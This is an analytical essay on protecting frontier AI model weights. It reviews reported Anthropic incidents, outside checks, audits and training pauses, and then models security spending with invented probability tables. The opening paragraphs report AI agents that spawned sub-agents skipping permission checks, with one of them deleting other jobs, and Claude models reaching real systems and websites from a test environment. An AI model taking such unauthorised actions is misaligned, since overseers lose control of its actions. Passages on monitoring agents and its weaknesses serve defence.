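In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't recording gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of very sensitive computers. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no records to confirm this.

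The same suppliers' platforms had run for 11 months without filters against biological-weapons requests. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody could tell whether the filters had failed or had found nothing to flag. A decoy that raises no alerts leaves the same uncertainty.

Claude models also got out of test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three cases of unauthorized access to real computer systems to a misconfigured environment, run by a third party, that let the models reach the internet. In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did this before it had better ways to monitor that access, and the same reasoning favors output limits.

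Outsiders or visible damage, rather than any alarm on the company's side, exposed the files, the contractors' key and the unrecorded agents. That supports spending on logs and detection, and a fake API key on the suppliers' platform might have caught the contractors sooner. But a company that publishes its incidents looks worse than one that keeps quiet, so these cases don't show that Anthropic is less secure than its rivals. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that machine learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure" compared with other software, partly because the industry was rushing to market. Some of the standard tools came with a warning that they weren't meant for secure environments.

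### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. That system might catch a model trying to steal its own weights, but it is separate from the barriers around the weights.

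Anthropic's policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out something important. The reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in the company. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but doesn't assess results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has conceded the weakness of company reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

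Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The agreement is voluntary, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing the December 31 deadline. The auditors will monitor model safety, which may or may not include the security of the weights.

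Four numbers would tell an auditor a great deal:

- how many full copies of the weights exist
- how many people can read them
- the most data that can leave the protected systems in a day
- the minutes between someone using a planted key and the account closing

An auditor could confirm all four to the government or the public without revealing anything that would help a thief much.

### What is in short supply

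Cash isn't the main constraint for the largest developers. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

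Even with that much money, Anthropic was still short of people. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier in the year. These employees already know the company's systems, which saves months of training, but engineers who build models aren't necessarily good at keeping spies out. The transfers also don't supply the veterans of state-level operations that RAND calls for at SL4.

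It is somewhat unclear how much the delay sets Anthropic back. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished one round of training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Amodei said that smaller-scale research would make up part of the lost time. The delay does not protect weights that already exist, but it postpones the arrival of a more valuable target and frees skilled people in the meantime.

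Training pauses have become more common. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its July incidents and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. Both pauses concerned the behavior of AI agents, but they show that developers will give up research time when their leaders are worried enough.

Researchers' time is the other scarce resource, and security measures use it up without anyone approving a budget. If an output limit took two hours a month from each of 500 researchers, as they waited for results or rewrote code, the total would be 1,000 hours, or the work of about six full-time people. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its security goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities."

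### How much security is worth buying

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly general assumptions, a company should never spend more on protecting a piece of information than about 37 percent of the loss it expects from a breach. That expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by what the breach would cost.

A simple case shows where the number comes from. Let *v* be the chance of a theft with no extra spending and *L* the loss it would cause, so the expected loss is *vL*. Assume that spending *z* lowers the chance to *v*e^(−*kz*), so each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The company minimizes the total of spending and expected loss, *z* + *vL*e^(−*kz*), by spending ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of *vL*, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*, which never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37.

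The rule gives a ceiling, and the best amount to spend is often well below it. In an invented example, a developer would lose $1 billion if someone stole its weights, the chance of theft is 20 percent, and every $20 million spent on security halves the remaining chance. Its expected loss before that spending is $200 million, so the ceiling is about $74 million. The best amount is about $56 million, which leaves a 2.9 percent chance of theft.

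Most of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people other than the developer, though. If the thief used the model to attack hospitals or build weapons, the developer would bear only part of the loss. If the total loss to society were $50 billion, the best amount to spend on security would be about $169 million, which would leave a 0.06 percent chance of theft. A developer that weighed only its own losses would accept a risk 50 times as high.

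Gordon and Loeb later extended their model to include losses that fall on others, but using that version requires an estimate of those losses, and nobody has a reliable one for a stolen frontier model. Other economists have constructed cases in which the best amount to spend on security exceeds 37 percent of the expected loss.

Ladish reached a similar conclusion in his 2024 talk without the mathematics. He thought companies had enough reason of their own to reach SL3, and some perhaps SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it alone at a disadvantage. Even as a rough guess, this figure explains why a developer's preferred order of work may differ from the one that best protects the public, since a company mostly suffers from criminals and competitors while the public has more to fear from states.

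### A worked comparison

The probabilities in this comparison are invented. To steal the weights, an intruder must get in, avoid being caught while inside, and copy the weights out. A state intruder starts with chances of 90, 80 and 80 percent at these steps, so the chance of a theft is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 percent. A criminal has the same chances once inside but only a 30 percent chance of getting in, so the chance of a theft is about 19 percent.

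Better basic security lowers the state's chance of getting in to 80 percent and the criminal's to 5 percent, because the criminal depends more on old flaws and weak passwords. Better logs also lower the chance of avoiding capture to 70 percent. Decoys raise an alert in 60 percent of intrusions. If staff act in time on 30 percent of those alerts, decoys stop 18 percent of the thefts that would otherwise succeed, and if they act in time on 90 percent, decoys stop 54 percent. An output limit lowers the chance of copying out the weights to 20 percent.

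| Option | Theft by a state | Theft by a criminal |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58% | 19% |
| Better basic security | 45% | 3% |
| Decoys, staff act on 30% of alerts | 47% | 16% |
| Decoys, staff act on 90% of alerts | 26% | 9% |
| Output limit | 14% | 5% |

The output limit works best against the state, and basic security works best against the criminal. Against the state, decoys work better than basic security if staff usually respond, and slightly worse if they usually don't.

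Developers face theft by both criminals and states. If every theft counts equally, the output limit prevents more thefts than basic security does, unless criminals make more than about 15 serious attempts for each attempt by a state. That ratio is possible because there are far more criminals than intelligence services, although few criminals look for model weights.

States also try more than once. A state that made five independent attempts would succeed at least once 95 percent of the time against better basic security, 79 percent against decoys whose alerts staff respond to well, and 54 percent against the output limit. None of the three is good enough by itself. Using all of them, with staff acting on 90 percent of alerts, cuts the chance of success to about 5 percent for a single attempt and 23 percent for five.

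### Where the order changes

The ranking depends on the inputs, and some of them need to move only a little to change it.

| Input | Value used | What changes the order |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the staff act on | 30% or 90% | Above 37%, decoys beat basic security against a state |
| Intrusions that set off a decoy | 60% | Below 22%, decoys lose to basic security against a state even if the staff act on every alert |
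| State's chance of copying under an output limit | 20% | Above 37%, well-answered decoys beat the limit; above 62%, basic security does too |
| Criminal's chance of getting in after better basics | 5% | Above 9%, the output limit beats basic security |

The output limit's lead is the easiest to lose in practice. A limit that covers research servers but not the servers that answer customers might lower a state's chance of copying only to 60 percent. The chance of theft would then be 43 percent, only slightly lower than with basic security. Exempting some copies from the limit, such as those for a new data center, has the same effect.

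Decoys are vulnerable to a skilled intruder. On a real network, where the share of decoys is far smaller than in the Tularosa study, an intruder who recognizes most of them could easily fall below the 22 percent threshold.

Basic security does worse against a state that gets in with a zero-day. If better logs were the only part of it that helped, the chance of theft would be 50 percent, and decoys would do better even if their alerts were handled poorly.

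A developer can measure some of these inputs, and the measurements are more useful than any general ranking. The weekend test with a planted key shows how often and how fast staff respond. Professional testers can show how many decoys an intruder touches, and an output rate limit shows how much a thief could copy before being discovered.

The calculation also treats the options as separate, but they help one another. If a company already had decoys, and better logs and access control raised the share of alerts that staff act on from 30 to 90 percent, the state's chance of theft would fall from 47 to 21 percent. An output limit has a similar effect because it gives staff more time. With a limit and decoys whose alerts staff seldom act on, the chance is 12 percent. If the extra time let staff act on 90 percent of alerts, it would be 7 percent. Basic security and output limits are therefore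 worth more than the first table suggests once a company has some decoys.

### Gains for each month of work

The options also take different amounts of work. The next table adds invented figures for staff time and divides the fall in the chance of theft, in percentage points, by the months of work. "Narrow basics" means second login checks, fast patching of systems that face the internet, and deleting unused accounts and spare copies of the weights. The table assumes that these measures bring two thirds of the benefit of better basic security for a tenth of the work.

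| Work | Staff-months | Points a month, state | Points a month, criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwires, with 30% of alerts acted on | 1 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Narrow basics | 6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Faster response to tripwires (30% to 90%) | 12 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Output limit | 24 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| All of better basic security | 60 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Tripwires rank first because they take little work, even though they stop few thefts as long as most alerts go unanswered. A second month spent planting more of them would add much less than the first. Company-wide basic security comes last, but a developer can do the narrow part of it early.

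The 24 staff-months for the output limit cover only the security team's work. If 500 researchers each lost two hours a month, that would add 75 staff-months in the first year, and the gain against a state would fall from 1.8 points per staff-month to about 0.4. Better tools that cut the loss to half an hour would raise the gain to about 1. Engineers who build those tools may do as much to protect the weights as the engineers who set the limit. Anthropic's decision to test how much isolation would reduce productivity before adopting it makes sense for the same reason.

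### The order of work

For a developer with weak basics, meaning one that can't list every copy of its weights or doesn't reliably answer alarms at night, the example suggests this order:

1. Do the narrow basics, starting with the spare copies of the weights. At the same time, let one engineer plant a few dozen fake keys near the real ones.
2. Run the weekend test and fix whatever it exposes. Add an automatic cutoff for anyone who uses a planted key.
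3. Put an output limit on the research servers. Start with a loose one, build the tools that researchers need, and then tighten it.
4. Work through the rest of basic security in the background, beginning with the accounts and machines closest to the weights.

Such a developer should leave decoy servers and a second make of firewall alone for now.

A developer with strong basics starts from different numbers. It already has the 45 percent chance of theft by a state and the 3 percent chance of theft by a criminal, so more patching buys very little. From there an output limit cuts the state's chance to 11 percent, and well-answered decoys cut it to 21 percent. Its order is therefore:

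1. Extend the output limit to every route out of the protected systems, including customer traffic, and move it into hardware.
2. Plant tripwires around the weights, if it hasn't already, and raise the share of alerts that staff act on.
3. Cut the number of people who can read the weights or approve changes to the code that handles them, since insiders are now one of the easiest ways left.
4. Give the barriers around the weights separate administrators and management tools. Different suppliers can wait until the next data center.
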